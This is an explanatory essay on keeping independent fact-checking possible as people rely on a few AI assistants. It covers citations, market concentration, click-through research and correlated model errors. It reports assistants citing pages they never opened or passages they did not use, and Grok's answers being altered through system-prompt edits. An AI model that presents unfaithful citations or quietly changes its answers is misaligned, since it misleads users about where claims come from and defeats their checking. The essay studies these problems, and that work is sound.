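# Keeping independent fact-checking possible when most questions go to a few AI assistants

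## What independent checking is and how AI assistants changed it

Independent fact-checking means testing a claim against evidence that does not come from whoever made the claim. Reporters, encyclopedia editors, librarians, archivists and professional fact-checkers do it as part of their jobs, and everyone else does a little of it when they look something up. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people have increasingly looked things up through AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which answer questions in their own words, with or without links. A few companies run most of these assistants. About half of American adults use AI chatbots, and about 42 percent of those users search for information with them, according to a Pew Research Center survey that McQue cites in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026).

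### One claim, two routes

Suppose a woman hears from a neighbour that the town council has raised the yearly fee for a resident's parking permit from $40 to $60. She types a few words into a search engine and gets a list of links. She opens a story in the local paper, which gives the new fee and the date of the meeting. Then she finds the minutes on the council's own site. The minutes record the motion, the vote of four to three, and a provision the paper left out that lets residents over 70 keep paying $40. This takes her perhaps six minutes.

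A man down the street asks an assistant instead. Within seconds it tells him that the council did raise the fee to $60. There may be a small link to the newspaper underneath. The answer is right for most of the town, but if he is 71 it is wrong for him, and nothing on the screen would make him suspect that.

A primary source is the record, dataset, document or witness from which a factual claim first comes, in this case the minutes. A verification path is a sequence of steps by which a person can get from a claim to evidence for or against it, such as the woman's steps from the neighbour's remark to the minutes. Most claims have more than one such path (she could also have phoned the town clerk). A gateway is a service through which people reach information made by others, such as the search engine or the assistant. Both people used a gateway, but they stopped at different points.

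She would have gained very little by opening a second news site that had rewritten the first one's story, since a misprint in the original would appear in both. Sources are independent when their errors have no common cause, so an error in one does not make an error in the other more likely. A reporter's own notes from the public gallery and the clerk's minutes are close to independent. The reporter may mishear a figure and the clerk may mistype it, but they are unlikely to record the same wrong figure unless both copied it from a faulty agenda. Sources can be more or less independent, and counting them does not show how independent they are.

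### What checking needs

Independent checking requires people who produce and record evidence, ways for others to reach it, and people able and willing to look. In the town, that means a clerk and a reporter at the meeting, a council website that search engines can find (and ideally an archive that keeps the minutes after the site is redesigned), and somebody with six minutes to spare and a reason to doubt the neighbour. If any one of these is missing, the checking stops. The woman can't check the claim if the minutes are locked in a cabinet, or if nobody took notes for a search engine to find.

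Most residents will never check the fee, and they don't have to. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) points out that no one has the time or capacity to master every subject, so everyone depends on the testimony and expertise of others. That was true long before AI. People who take things on trust are protected because somebody else can check, and sometimes does, and because the newspaper and the council both know it.

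The three needs also depend on each other. Taxes pay the clerk's salary, but readers and advertisers pay the reporter's, so if people stop visiting the paper, there will eventually be no reporter in the gallery.

### How an assistant composes an answer

With a search engine, the woman chose the links, compared the pages and drew the conclusion herself. AI systems may combine search, filtering, synthesis and presentation in a single interface (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026, *AI as Part of Self*), and the user loses sight of the sources at several points in that process.

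An AI assistant is built on a language model, a program whose makers have adjusted billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts text well. This training encodes a great many facts in the parameters, up to some cutoff date, but no index of which page each fact came from. When an assistant answers from this memory alone, the link between each fact and its source was already lost during training.

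An assistant can search the web for recent information. ChatGPT may do so automatically when a question would benefit from it, according to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*. It sometimes uses outside search providers, and then it typically rewrites the question into one or more narrower queries. In OpenAI's example, a researcher's question about the latest cancer drugs aimed at a protein named CCR8 becomes "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". Google's guide for website owners describes a similar step behind AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. In its example, a question about a weedy lawn leads to parallel searches on herbicides, on removing weeds without chemicals and on prevention. This rewriting often helps, but the user did not choose the search terms, which affect what the search finds. A query about a parking fee "increase" will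 find the news story, but it may take a query about "exemptions" to find the line for the over-70s.

The queries run against a search index, a searchable copy of web pages gathered by a crawler (a program that copies pages). To appear in Google's AI features, a page has to be in that index and be eligible for a snippet, the short extract shown with a search result. If the council posts its minutes in a form the crawler can't use, they will be missing from the answer, and the user won't be told. Ordinary search can miss the minutes too, but a person looking at a list of links can at least notice that none of them leads to the council.

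AI assistants can cite a page without opening it. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested assistants on 225 facts that had changed after the models' training. One was GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, running with its own web search. In 53.6 percent of the episodes in which it searched, Luna answered from snippets without opening any page. In one case the prompt gave the date as 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna ran one search, got 18 results, opened none of them and answered yes, citing PayPal's own website. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. The link was genuine, but the article was old. A user who glanced at the domain name would probably have trusted the answer more.

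The next step is synthesis, where the model combines what it retrieved with what it learned in training. Marchal and colleagues note that how current models weigh conflicting sources remains largely opaque, though researchers can observe part of this process inside small open models. Walters and colleagues gave three such models a footballer's current Wikipedia page and a fact sheet naming his old club, then tracked how the two clubs ranked through the successive layers of computation. When two of the models got the answer wrong, the new club had ranked higher partway through the upper layers, but the old club overtook it at the end. The current page had therefore affected the computation, but a reader can't tell that from the finished answer.

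Readers naturally take the citation at the end of an answer as the place the answer came from. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether models had used the passages they retrieved. They took a value, such as a date, that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. If the model still gave the original value, it had answered from memory instead of using the passages. Across six open models, all far smaller than the leading commercial ones, between 1.2 and 15.7 percent of the claims came from memory. The four larger models attached a citation to at least 89 percent of those claims, about as often as when they had used the passages.

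Abbas and colleagues therefore separate a correct citation, where the page supports the claim, from a faithful one, where the page also helped produce the claim. Faithfulness matters less for someone checking a parking fee. If the link leads to the minutes and the minutes give $60, the fee is $60, however the assistant reached its answer. Faithfulness matters more when the model picked a secondary page because it agreed with an answer already made, since the model would have been unlikely to pick a page that disagreed. Users also can't assume that a cited page supports the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) found that research agents built on leading models usually gave working links to relevant pages, but those pages often failed to support the specific claim.

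An assistant can also draw on pages that its answer doesn't cite. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that Perplexity's Sonar models visited about ten relevant pages per query and cited three or four. Their data are from spring 2025, which is old for this technology.

OpenAI itself advises users to open the cited source and check that it supports the answer. This is good advice that gets users checking answers themselves again, but it works only if they follow it.

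### The worry

One provider's error, bias, outage or unannounced change can reach a very large number of people at once, and the sources that would expose it may by then have lost their readers and their income. A misprint in the local paper misleads one town until the town clerk or a rival paper corrects it. A widely used assistant can spread a mistake everywhere, but this becomes really dangerous only if sources like the clerk and the rival paper are no longer publishing corrections.

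AI assistants' answers have already changed without notice. Companies steer their assistants partly through a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. In May 2025, Grok, the assistant of Elon Musk's company xAI, began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. One of those questions was about a baseball player's salary. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, then blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt. That July, Fortune (2025) reported that users saw Grok's answers shift to the political right. One outside programmer attributed the shift to another edit of the prompt, this time by xAI itself.

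According to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), the US government's chatbot on America.gov contradicted President Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election when it opened on 29 September 2026. Within about two days, it had stopped addressing some political questions, though it continued to debunk other claims. The newspaper reported speculation that the administration had interfered, but that does not establish the cause.

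People caught the Grok episodes quickly, but Grok was posting in public, where strangers could compare its replies and reporters could ask about them. Most conversations with assistants are private, so someone who gets a changed answer has no easy way to know what the answer was last week or what other people are getting.

Outages are the least insidious of these problems because everyone notices them. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed within a few hours of each other, which Walker called unusual in *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026). OpenAI cited a routing error, Anthropic cited an infrastructure issue, and Grok's owner, by then named SpaceXAI, cited a failure at its Memphis computing centre that also affected "compute partners". No public information confirmed a common cause, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026).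 Still, someone who turned to a second assistant that morning could have found it down too.

The other half of the worry is that publishers will lose money. They let search engines index their pages because the engines sent them visitors, whose attention they could sell. *How AI-Driven Search May Reshape Democracy, Economics, and Human Agency* (Pattison, Ricks and Wihbey, 2025) describes the fear that this arrangement will end if people get their answers without visiting the publishers' pages, though Google disputes that its AI summaries have reduced total clicks. The paper also raises the less discussed problem of correcting errors. If an AI Overview gives the wrong rules for a public park, readers have no ready way to get the mistake fixed, even when the answer includes links, whereas they could write to the editor of a newspaper that made the same mistake.

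### The case on the other side

Many people reject this comparison and argue, with good reason, that assistants make checking easier. Checking used to take six minutes, and most people didn't do it for most claims. The man with the assistant can now ask whether there are any exemptions and where the meeting minutes list them, and he may well learn in twenty seconds what the newspaper left out. The experiments in which Luna endorsed a former chief executive also found that turning on search raised accuracy in judging claims by 27 to 42 percentage points across the models tested. Marchal and colleagues plausibly predict that assistants will allow fact-checking at a much larger scale and help laypeople dealing with a doctor, lawyer or broker by explaining jargon, looking for conflicts of interest and suggesting questions to ask.

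Access to information was also concentrated before AI assistants. One company's search ranking determined what much of the world saw first, and few outsiders could tell why it placed one link above another. Many towns had a single newspaper, and nobody else in town was in a position to catch its mistakes. Pattison and colleagues concede that web search had similar problems before generative AI, and that Google's earlier "direct answers" already steered people towards its own services. But they argue that a list of links kept the competing sources in view, while a summary gives a single verdict.

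The optimists are right that a single check now takes less time and effort. While the sources are intact, an assistant that searches is a better checking tool than most people have ever had. Their argument is a much weaker answer to the second half of the worry. An assistant can find the exemption in twenty seconds only if a clerk wrote it down and a crawler could reach the page. If the claim is about something the council would rather not record, the assistant depends on a reporter. A million quick checks made through one assistant can also all contain the same mistake.

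How serious the danger is therefore depends on things people can measure, so the work starts with those: how far people rely on a few assistants, whether sources that agree are really independent, what the assistants get wrong, and whether even accurate ones can shrink the stock of shared knowledge. The practical work comes next, beginning with sustaining reference works, local reporting, fact-checkers and archives, then moving to the routes to original sources and to helping people check answers for themselves. Choosing policies comes last, because a regulator or funder who starts there won't know which of the three needs is failing.

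## Measuring how much people depend on a few assistants

Market share alone is a poor measure of how much people depend on an AI assistant, because it doesn't show whether they also use other sources. People who use the most visited assistant may still read newspapers and phone the town clerk, while users of one with a tiny share may look nowhere else. Measuring dependence also requires knowing how often people open the sources behind an answer and what they do when an assistant changes or disappears. Both are harder to find out than market share, but more informative.

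### How use divides among companies

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, or HHI. They square each company's percentage share of the market and add up the results. A single company with the whole market scores 10,000, and ten equal companies score 1,000. The US Department of Justice calls a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce it, which is easier to picture.

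Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) gives shares of website visits for seven large assistants in October, as estimated by the analytics firm Similarweb. ChatGPT had 56.6 percent of the visits, Gemini had 24.7 percent and Claude had 11.7 percent. The other four were far behind, with 3.5 percent for DeepSeek, 1.9 for Grok, 0.8 for Perplexity and 0.7 for Microsoft Copilot. ChatGPT contributes 3,204 points to the index, Gemini 610, Claude 137 and the other four 17 combined. The total is about 3,970, equivalent to two and a half companies of equal size. For search engines, Searchlab's *Search engine market share statistics 2026* (2026) compiles figures from another analytics firm, Statcounter, which put Google at 91.05 percent and Bing at 4.8. The same arithmetic on these and other published shares gives the following results.

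| What the shares count | Month | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to seven assistants' websites, worldwide | October 2025 | ChatGPT, 73.1% | 5,580 |
| Visits to seven assistants' websites, worldwide | October 2026 | ChatGPT, 56.6% | 3,970 |
| Visits to seven assistants' websites, US | October 2026 | ChatGPT, 62.9% | 4,460 |
| Visits to seven assistants' websites, UK | September 2026 | ChatGPT, 68.2% | 5,030 |
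| Visits to seven assistants' websites, Italy | September 2026 | Gemini, 44.8% | 3,960 |
| Visits that search engines send to other sites, worldwide | October 2026 | Google, 91.05% | 8,320 |

Assistants are much less concentrated than search engines, and they became less so over the year. This is a problem for the argument that assistants have put access to information under the control of fewer companies. One reply is that the two markets overlap. Google owns Gemini and produces AI Overviews, so someone who moves from Google's links to Gemini still relies on Google. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search volume had reached a fifth of Google's, counting only requests that trigger a web search, according to Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*. A market of just those two would have an HHI of about 7,200. Whether search engines and assistants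 are counted together therefore affects measured concentration more than a year of competition among assistants does.

The list of seven assistants also omits some large ones. Meta AI runs inside Meta's own apps, where Similarweb can't separate its visits, and Momentic excludes big Chinese assistants such as Doubao. The missing assistants would need about a third of all use, scattered among many small companies, to pull the index below 1,800, so "highly concentrated" is a safe description even though the exact figure of 3,970 is uncertain.

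Website visits also leave out phone app use, and they count frequent users many times. Counting people instead gives ChatGPT a smaller lead. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT had 46.4 percent of monthly users at the end of May 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026). ChatGPT's share of web visits that month was 53.7 percent. Neither count separates factual questions, the ones that matter here, from writing, coding and chat.

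Some figures that look like market shares measure something else. Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026) describes its series as a share of referrals, meaning visits that assistants send to other websites. The series therefore barely registers an assistant that people use heavily without following its links. ChatGPT's share of referrals fell from 80.48 percent in September 2026 to 51.58 percent in October, while its share of visits to assistants moved by less than one point. An analyst using the referral series would have seen the index drop from at least 6,480 to about 3,730 in a month.

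Assistants with different brands can rely on the same models and search indexes. Copilot sends its users' questions to models from OpenAI and Microsoft, and Perplexity uses other companies' models. Adding all of Copilot's share to ChatGPT's raises the HHI by only about 80 points, but most use of Copilot happens inside Windows, the Edge browser and Microsoft 365, which web figures don't cover. Shared use of search indexes is even harder to trace, because the published shares don't show how many of ChatGPT's answers draw on each of its outside search providers. A regulator with the power to demand records should calculate the HHI by brand, by model and by search index. If the figure by search index is far higher than the figure by brand, users have less choice among assistants than they appear to.

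Market shares overstate dependence when people use several services. EMARKETER's *Google and ChatGPT's shared audience lets AI influence discovery without unseating search* reports a 95 percent overlap between ChatGPT and Google users. If two people each split their questions evenly between the two services, the shares are the same as if one person used only ChatGPT and the other only Google, but the people who use both can carry on when either service fails.

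### How many people open a source

The best evidence on whether people stop at the AI's answer comes from an experiment on Google's AI Overviews. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited US participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Participants had to use mainly Google and Chrome, on a desktop computer, and their recent browsing history had to show regular use. The 1,065 who qualified installed a browser extension for two weeks in early 2026.

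The extension left Google unchanged for 396 participants. For another 374, it deleted every AI Overview before they could see it and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. It also recorded when Google tried to show an Overview, so the researchers could compare searches where one appeared with searches where one would have appeared.

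In the April draft, people clicked through to outside websites 0.61 times per search without the Overview and 0.38 times with it. The share of searches with no such click rose from 54 to 72 percent. When Google had no Overview to show, the two groups behaved alike, as expected if the extension changed nothing else. PPC Land, a marketing news site, dates the latest revision to 17 June 2026. In that version, the Overview cut clicks on ordinary results by 39.8 percent, compared with 38 percent in April, and raised zero-click searches, in which the user opens no results, by 34.5 percent, compared with 33 percent.

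These percentages apply only to searches that produce an Overview, which were about 42 percent of the total. Across all searches, the April figures imply roughly 15 percent fewer clicks. That loss will grow if Google shows Overviews more often, even if people react to each one as they do now.

Nearly all of the drop in clicks came from Overviews at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80 percent of them. Clicks fell from 0.60 to 0.32 per search when an Overview was at the top, while Overviews further down made no difference. Google does not place Overviews at random, so the questions may also differ by position, but the pattern fits earlier research on attention to the top of a results page. The links inside Overviews did little to make up the loss. Agarwal and Sen report in a later summary of the work that these links accounted for about 8 percent of all clicks.

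People who saw Overviews did not rate their searches as better or easier. Over 95 percent of each group had either noticed no change or weren't sure, so the ratings probably don't reflect annoyance at a missing feature. When people clicked through to a website, they stayed as long whether or not the search had shown an Overview, which is hard to reconcile with Google's statement that Overviews send websites better visits. The experiment did not test whether people came away with the right answer. Someone who reads the wrong opening hours in an Overview may be satisfied until they arrive and find the place closed. Many of the lost clicks also would not have been attempts to check anything.

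Earlier figures came from observing people without changing what they saw. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. According to Searchlab, they clicked an ordinary result in 15 percent of visits to results pages without an AI summary. On pages with one, they clicked an ordinary result in 8 percent of visits and a link inside the summary in 1 percent. The summaries may not have caused the difference, because Google shows them for particular kinds of question, and people might click on fewer results for those questions anyway.

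Agarwal and Sen's control group gives a rough idea of how far observation alone can differ from an experiment. Had they only observed people, as Pew did, they would have found 40 percent fewer clicks on searches with an Overview (0.38 per search, against 0.63 without one), close to the 38 percent drop in the experiment. They would also have found a 44 percent higher share of zero-click searches (72 percent against 50), but the experiment found a rise of 33 percent. Observation alone was therefore nearly right about clicks but clearly exaggerated the rise in zero-click searches, and nobody could have known which result was accurate without the experiment.

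The most widely repeated number is the share of all Google searches that end without a click. Tech Newsday's *Google searches without clicks reach 68% as AI features expand* (2026) reports SparkToro's finding that this share reached 68.01 percent in the United States in the first four months of 2026, up from 60.45 percent in 2024. SparkToro includes clicks on advertisements and on Google's own services, such as Maps, while Agarwal and Sen count only clicks on ordinary links to outside websites, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Overviews can't explain most of the 68 percent, because SparkToro had already published a figure of 64.82 percent for 2020, years before Overviews existed. People have long searched for the weather or a football score and read the answer on the results page.

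Shi and colleagues measured how often people go from ChatGPT to outside sites, using browsing records from October 2024 to July 2025 for a panel of US households with desktop computers. People visited at least one outside site from 5.4 percent of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1 percent of Google queries. Over the ten months, the researchers detected no followed links from ChatGPT in 74.4 percent of the households that used it, compared with 9.6 percent for Google.

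The researchers could not see what people typed, and some ChatGPT requests, such as polishing a cover letter, need no source. They tried to allow for this by comparing the same household's use of the two services during similar browsing, but the gap between the services hardly changed. ChatGPT use was relatively common while people were browsing reference sites, yet those sessions were among the least likely to lead to an outside visit. Sessions during programming or academic browsing led to an outside visit about 13 percent of the time. The records also miss cases where someone copies a title into a new tab, and they end well over a year before the present.

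The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10 percent of people across its markets used chatbots for news each week, up from 7 percent a year earlier, and that 1 percent called them their main source of news. In the 27 markets where it asked about links, 4 percent said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original story, compared with 19 percent for search engines.

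The 4 percent who check the source are a share of everyone who took the survey, including people who never use a chatbot for news. Only 9 percent used a chatbot for news in those markets, so about 44 percent of those users check the source. Since the institute rounded both numbers, the true figure could be between 37 and 53 percent. The gap between chatbots and search engines mostly reflects how few people get news from chatbots, so it doesn't show that chatbot users are less careful.

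In the Reuters Institute's figures, 44 percent of people who use chatbots for news say they often click through, but browsing records show a click in only 5.4 percent of sessions. Some of the gap is probably due to people misremembering or giving answers that make them look good, as the Reuters Institute warns. But the two figures also count different things. The Reuters figure covers people in 27 markets who use chatbots for news and tend to follow it closely, while the browsing records cover every kind of use on American desktops. A woman who uses ChatGPT twenty times a week, three times for news, and opens the original story twice can truthfully say that she often clicks through for news, yet her browsing record will show clicks in 10 percent of sessions.

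Neither number measures how often people check. To get a useful rate, researchers could ask a group of people for their browsing records and their own account of the same week, then count only the sessions in which they asked a factual question. Encouragingly, the survey found that chatbot users who clicked through were more likely than users of search or social media to say they did so to verify the news or learn about its source.

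### When a gateway changes or disappears

How people use an assistant while it works reveals little about what they would do if it stopped. Several companies and governments have changed or removed a service that people relied on to find information, and researchers have sometimes done so in experiments.

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, recruited 2,354 desktop users, 96 percent of whom did most of their searching on Google. They asked one group to choose a default search engine and helped them set it, but only 1.2 percent of the Google users switched to Bing. They offered others money, usually $10, to use Bing for two weeks. With the $10 offer, 58 percent of Google users switched, and 33 percent of the switchers stayed with Bing when they could later choose freely. Many who stayed said Bing was better than they had expected.

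Another group received $10 to change their default to Bing for two days, and nobody told them to change it back. After two months, 46 percent of those who had switched were still using Bing. Of those who stayed, 38 percent said they preferred Bing, and 42 percent said they had forgotten to switch back or couldn't be bothered.

The most worrying result for fact-checking is imprecise. The researchers used a browser extension to secretly reverse the order of Bing's ordinary results for some of the people they had paid to try it, so the least relevant came first. These people noticed and rated Bing's quality lower, but Bing's share fell by only an estimated 3.4 percentage points. That drop is too small to distinguish from chance, though the true loss could be as large as 9 points. If people rarely leave a gateway when its results get visibly worse, they are unlikely to leave one because of errors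 they can't see.

Most of this probably applies to assistants too, since their users can also be inattentive or unaware of the alternatives. Switching may even be harder, because an assistant can hold years of a person's conversations. But market shares have recently shifted far more among assistants than they have among search engines in the past decade. Claude's share of visits rose from 2.3 to 11.7 percent in a year, without people being paid to try it.

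Google closed the Spanish edition of Google News in December 2014, after a new law required news aggregators to pay for the extracts they showed. Athey, Mobius and Pal, in *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption*, compared people who had used Google News with similar people who had not. Their data covered more than 100,000 people in Spain who used Microsoft products and had agreed to share their browsing, according to Copyright Evidence's *Athey, Mobius and Pal (2017)*. After the closure, the Google News users read about 20 percent less news overall and viewed 10 percent fewer pages on publishers' own sites, with small publishers losing the most. They read less breaking news and less news on topics their favourite outlets covered badly. Calzada and Gil (2020), in *What Do News Aggregators Do?*, found that daily visits to Spanish news outlets fell by 8 to 14 percent after the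 same closure.

Going straight to the newspapers did not fully make up for the loss of Google News. People stopped getting some kinds of news altogether, and small outlets lost readers who had only ever reached them through Google. The loss of readers at small outlets may not carry over to assistants. Google News was a page of links, so removing it closed a route to the sources. Removing AI Overviews had the opposite effect in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, because the links were still there underneath. The effect of losing an assistant will depend on whether its users still know another way to reach the sources.

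In August 2023, Meta responded to a similar law by removing news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada. This closely parallels an assistant quietly dropping a group of sources. The feed stays full, so people may not notice what is missing.

The most direct test of dependence would be to see what people do when they lose access to an assistant, but the best-known cases are poor tests. Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline in the country for about four weeks from the end of March 2023. ChatGPT was then only four months old, so all its Italian users had recently managed without it. People are more used to assistants now, but outages usually last only hours, which is too short to show what people would do without an assistant for a month.

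People's habits may shift as much when a gateway gains an ability as when it loses one. On 5 February 2025 OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. Shi and colleagues compared households that gained access with households that had used Gemini. ChatGPT use rose, and overall use of ordinary search engines showed no detectable change. But households that had searched relatively little before made 3.71 fewer searches a week, a fall of 35.8 percent. These households would also have the least practice at searching to fall back on.

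### A week without the assistant

None of these studies asked people whether they could still check a claim. A newsroom, library or town council can find out by having people do without their main assistant for a week. About forty volunteers are enough for a useful first attempt, which mainly takes the organiser's time.

The organiser first writes twenty claims, some true and some false, that a primary source can settle. The claims should include local and recent matters, such as whether residents over 70 pay the new fee for a parking permit. A colleague then tries to settle each claim from a primary source, without using any assistant, and notes how long it takes. The organiser removes any claim she can't settle, but should keep a record of it, because a missing public record is worth knowing about.

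The drill runs for two weeks. Half of the volunteers, picked at random, give up their main assistant in the first week and the other half in the second. Each person checks ten of the claims every week, and the organiser assigns them so that each claim is checked equally often with and without the assistant. This design compares each person's results with and without the assistant, and a holiday or a big news story affects both halves.

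The ban has to cover the company's models as well as its app. A ChatGPT user who moves to Copilot may still be getting answers from an OpenAI model, and a Gemini user will still see Google's AI answers at the top of its search results unless they choose the plain "Web" view. Other companies' assistants can stay available if volunteers record each use, and a later round can ban all assistants.

For each claim, volunteers write down where they looked first, the last source they opened, how many minutes they spent and what they concluded. If they gave up, they say why. For example, they may have found no sign that anyone had recorded the fact, found the record behind a paywall or a dead link, not known where to look, or run out of patience. These failures need different fixes, and a single success rate wouldn't show which ones occurred.

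Volunteers should also log the questions that come up in their own lives, to show whether they check things without being asked. The ten set claims only test whether they can check on request. If a volunteer looks up thirty things in the week with the assistant and eight in the week without, the assistant was helping them pursue many questions they would otherwise have dropped, and some of that may have been checking.

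The marker shouldn't know which week a log comes from. A claim counts as checked if the volunteer reached the right verdict and opened a source that supports it. Another assistant's answer doesn't count as a source, though the marker should note how often volunteers looked no further than that. Forty people with ten claims each make 400 attempts in each condition, which is probably enough to detect a fall from 80 to 70 percent, but not a fall of two or three points.

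Volunteers are likely to be good at looking things up, so the organiser should try to recruit some who rarely use a search engine. Some will cheat. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, many people in the AI Mode group installed other extensions to escape it. The organiser should therefore let volunteers record lapses without penalty. Nobody should go without the assistant for urgent medical or safety questions.

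An institution can run the same exercise by suspending its staff's AI assistant accounts for a week, with a way to restore them in an emergency. It should decide beforehand which tasks must continue and what failure rate would make it act, for instance by renewing a database subscription it was about to cancel. Once the planned version works, suspending the accounts for one day without warning would imitate an outage more closely.

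While forty people go without assistants for the drill, everyone else keeps using them and the local paper keeps whatever readers it still has, so the drill tests the routes for checking claims as they are now. To see whether those routes are getting worse, the organiser has to repeat the drill each year with the same kinds of claims. If a question about a council vote took six minutes to settle last year and nobody can settle it this year, the organiser can use the logs to see where people got stuck, then find out whether the paper has closed or the council has taken down its minutes.

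## Testing whether agreeing sources are independent

In the drill, volunteers could not settle a claim by asking another assistant, a rule some of them will find harsh. If assistants from two different companies both put the parking fee at $60, their agreement is some evidence that the figure is right, but much weaker evidence than most people would guess. Its strength depends on how often the two assistants make the same mistake.

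### Followers and witnesses

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considered whether a novice who hears two experts disagree, and can't judge the subject herself, should side with the one who has more supporters. He gave the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he says, true or false. Their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own word, however many followers he has.

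The argument rests on a rule of probability. When a source endorses a claim, the listener should multiply the odds that the claim is true by the probability of the endorsement if the claim were true, divided by its probability if the claim were false. If every source is right about yes-or-no claims 90 percent of the time, one endorsement multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1, or 9, and each further independent endorsement does the same. Someone who starts at even odds reaches 90 percent after one source and 98.8 percent after two. A slavish follower would have agreed with the guru whether the claim was true or false, so his endorsement multiplies the odds by 1, leaving them unchanged.

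A confirmation is worth the full 9 only if the two sources are conditionally independent, meaning that for someone who knows whether the claim is true, hearing one source's answer doesn't help predict the other's. Two good sources will agree most of the time because both are usually right, so a high rate of agreement doesn't show that they share errors.

Other philosophers replied that real followers are rarely so uncritical. David Coady, in *When Experts Disagree* (2006), argued that people use judgement in choosing whom to follow, so having followers is some evidence that a guru is reliable. Jennifer Lackey, in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013), argued that people can rely on a source and still watch for signs that it is wrong. If a follower repeats 95 percent of the guru's true statements but only half of his false ones, the follower's agreement multiplies the odds that a statement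 by the guru is true by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9.

Goldman's own reasoning gives the same result, because he required only that a follower be more likely to agree when the leader is right than when the leader is wrong. So the dispute is mostly about how many followers screen what they repeat, and how well. Coady's point also weakens as the crowd grows, since a thousand people may all have chosen the guru because of the same reputation. An editor who phones the town clerk before reprinting a rival's story adds evidence, but an assistant that summarises the story does so only if it would sometimes have rejected the story.

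### Counting sources that share errors

Most pairs of sources fall somewhere between full independence and one source repeating whatever the other says. Their error correlation, r, measures how closely their errors coincide. It is 0 if they are wrong together no more often than chance would produce, and 1 if each is wrong whenever the other is. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the exact formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If each accepts a share p of false claims, both accept p² + r × p(1 − p) of them.

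With p at 10 percent and r at 0.6, both sources accept 6.4 percent of false claims, compared with 1 percent if they were independent. If the same p and r apply to true claims, both sources accept 86.4 percent of those. Their agreement therefore multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 86.4/6.4, or 13.5. One source alone would multiply the odds by 9, so the second source multiplies them by only another 1.5.

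For larger groups there is a convenient shortcut, which comes from the variance of an average. Variance measures how widely a quantity scatters. If n sources each have variance v and every pair has correlation r, their average has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, as the derivation in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows. The average of m independent sources would have variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

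m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five assistants with r = 0.6 count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent sources. Adding more assistants barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, or about 1.7 here. The table assumes that each source is right 90 percent of the time and that the claim starts at even odds.

| Error correlation r | Agreement of a second source multiplies the odds by | Chance the claim is true once two agree | Effective number of five sources |
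|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 98.8% | 5 |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 96.7% | 2.8 |
| 0.4 | 2.0 | 94.8% | 1.9 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 93.1% | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 1 |

The effective number is only a guide, because it describes how steady an average is, while a fact-checker wants to know how likely a unanimous group is to be wrong. Correlations between pairs don't determine that probability. If five sources with r = 0.6 all copy one answer on 60 percent of questions and work independently on the rest, their unanimous endorsement of a claim raises the odds that it is true by a factor of 13. If the sources are correlated because some questions are hard for all five and others are easy for all five, the factor can be about 23, with the same accuracy and the same r. For five independent sources, the factor would be 59,049.

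### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models tested on 14,042 questions from one public leaderboard, pairs did so 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models tested on 12,032 questions from another leaderboard, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent.

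Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If that still holds, a second assistant's opinion becomes less useful as AI improves, even though the first assistant's answer becomes more trustworthy.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The average r was 0.39, so the nine models counted as 2.2 independent votes. They were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 90.9 percent of those answers were right. Nine independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. People disagree about some of these sentences, so the test is an imperfect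 stand-in for questions of fact, such as the amount of a parking fee.

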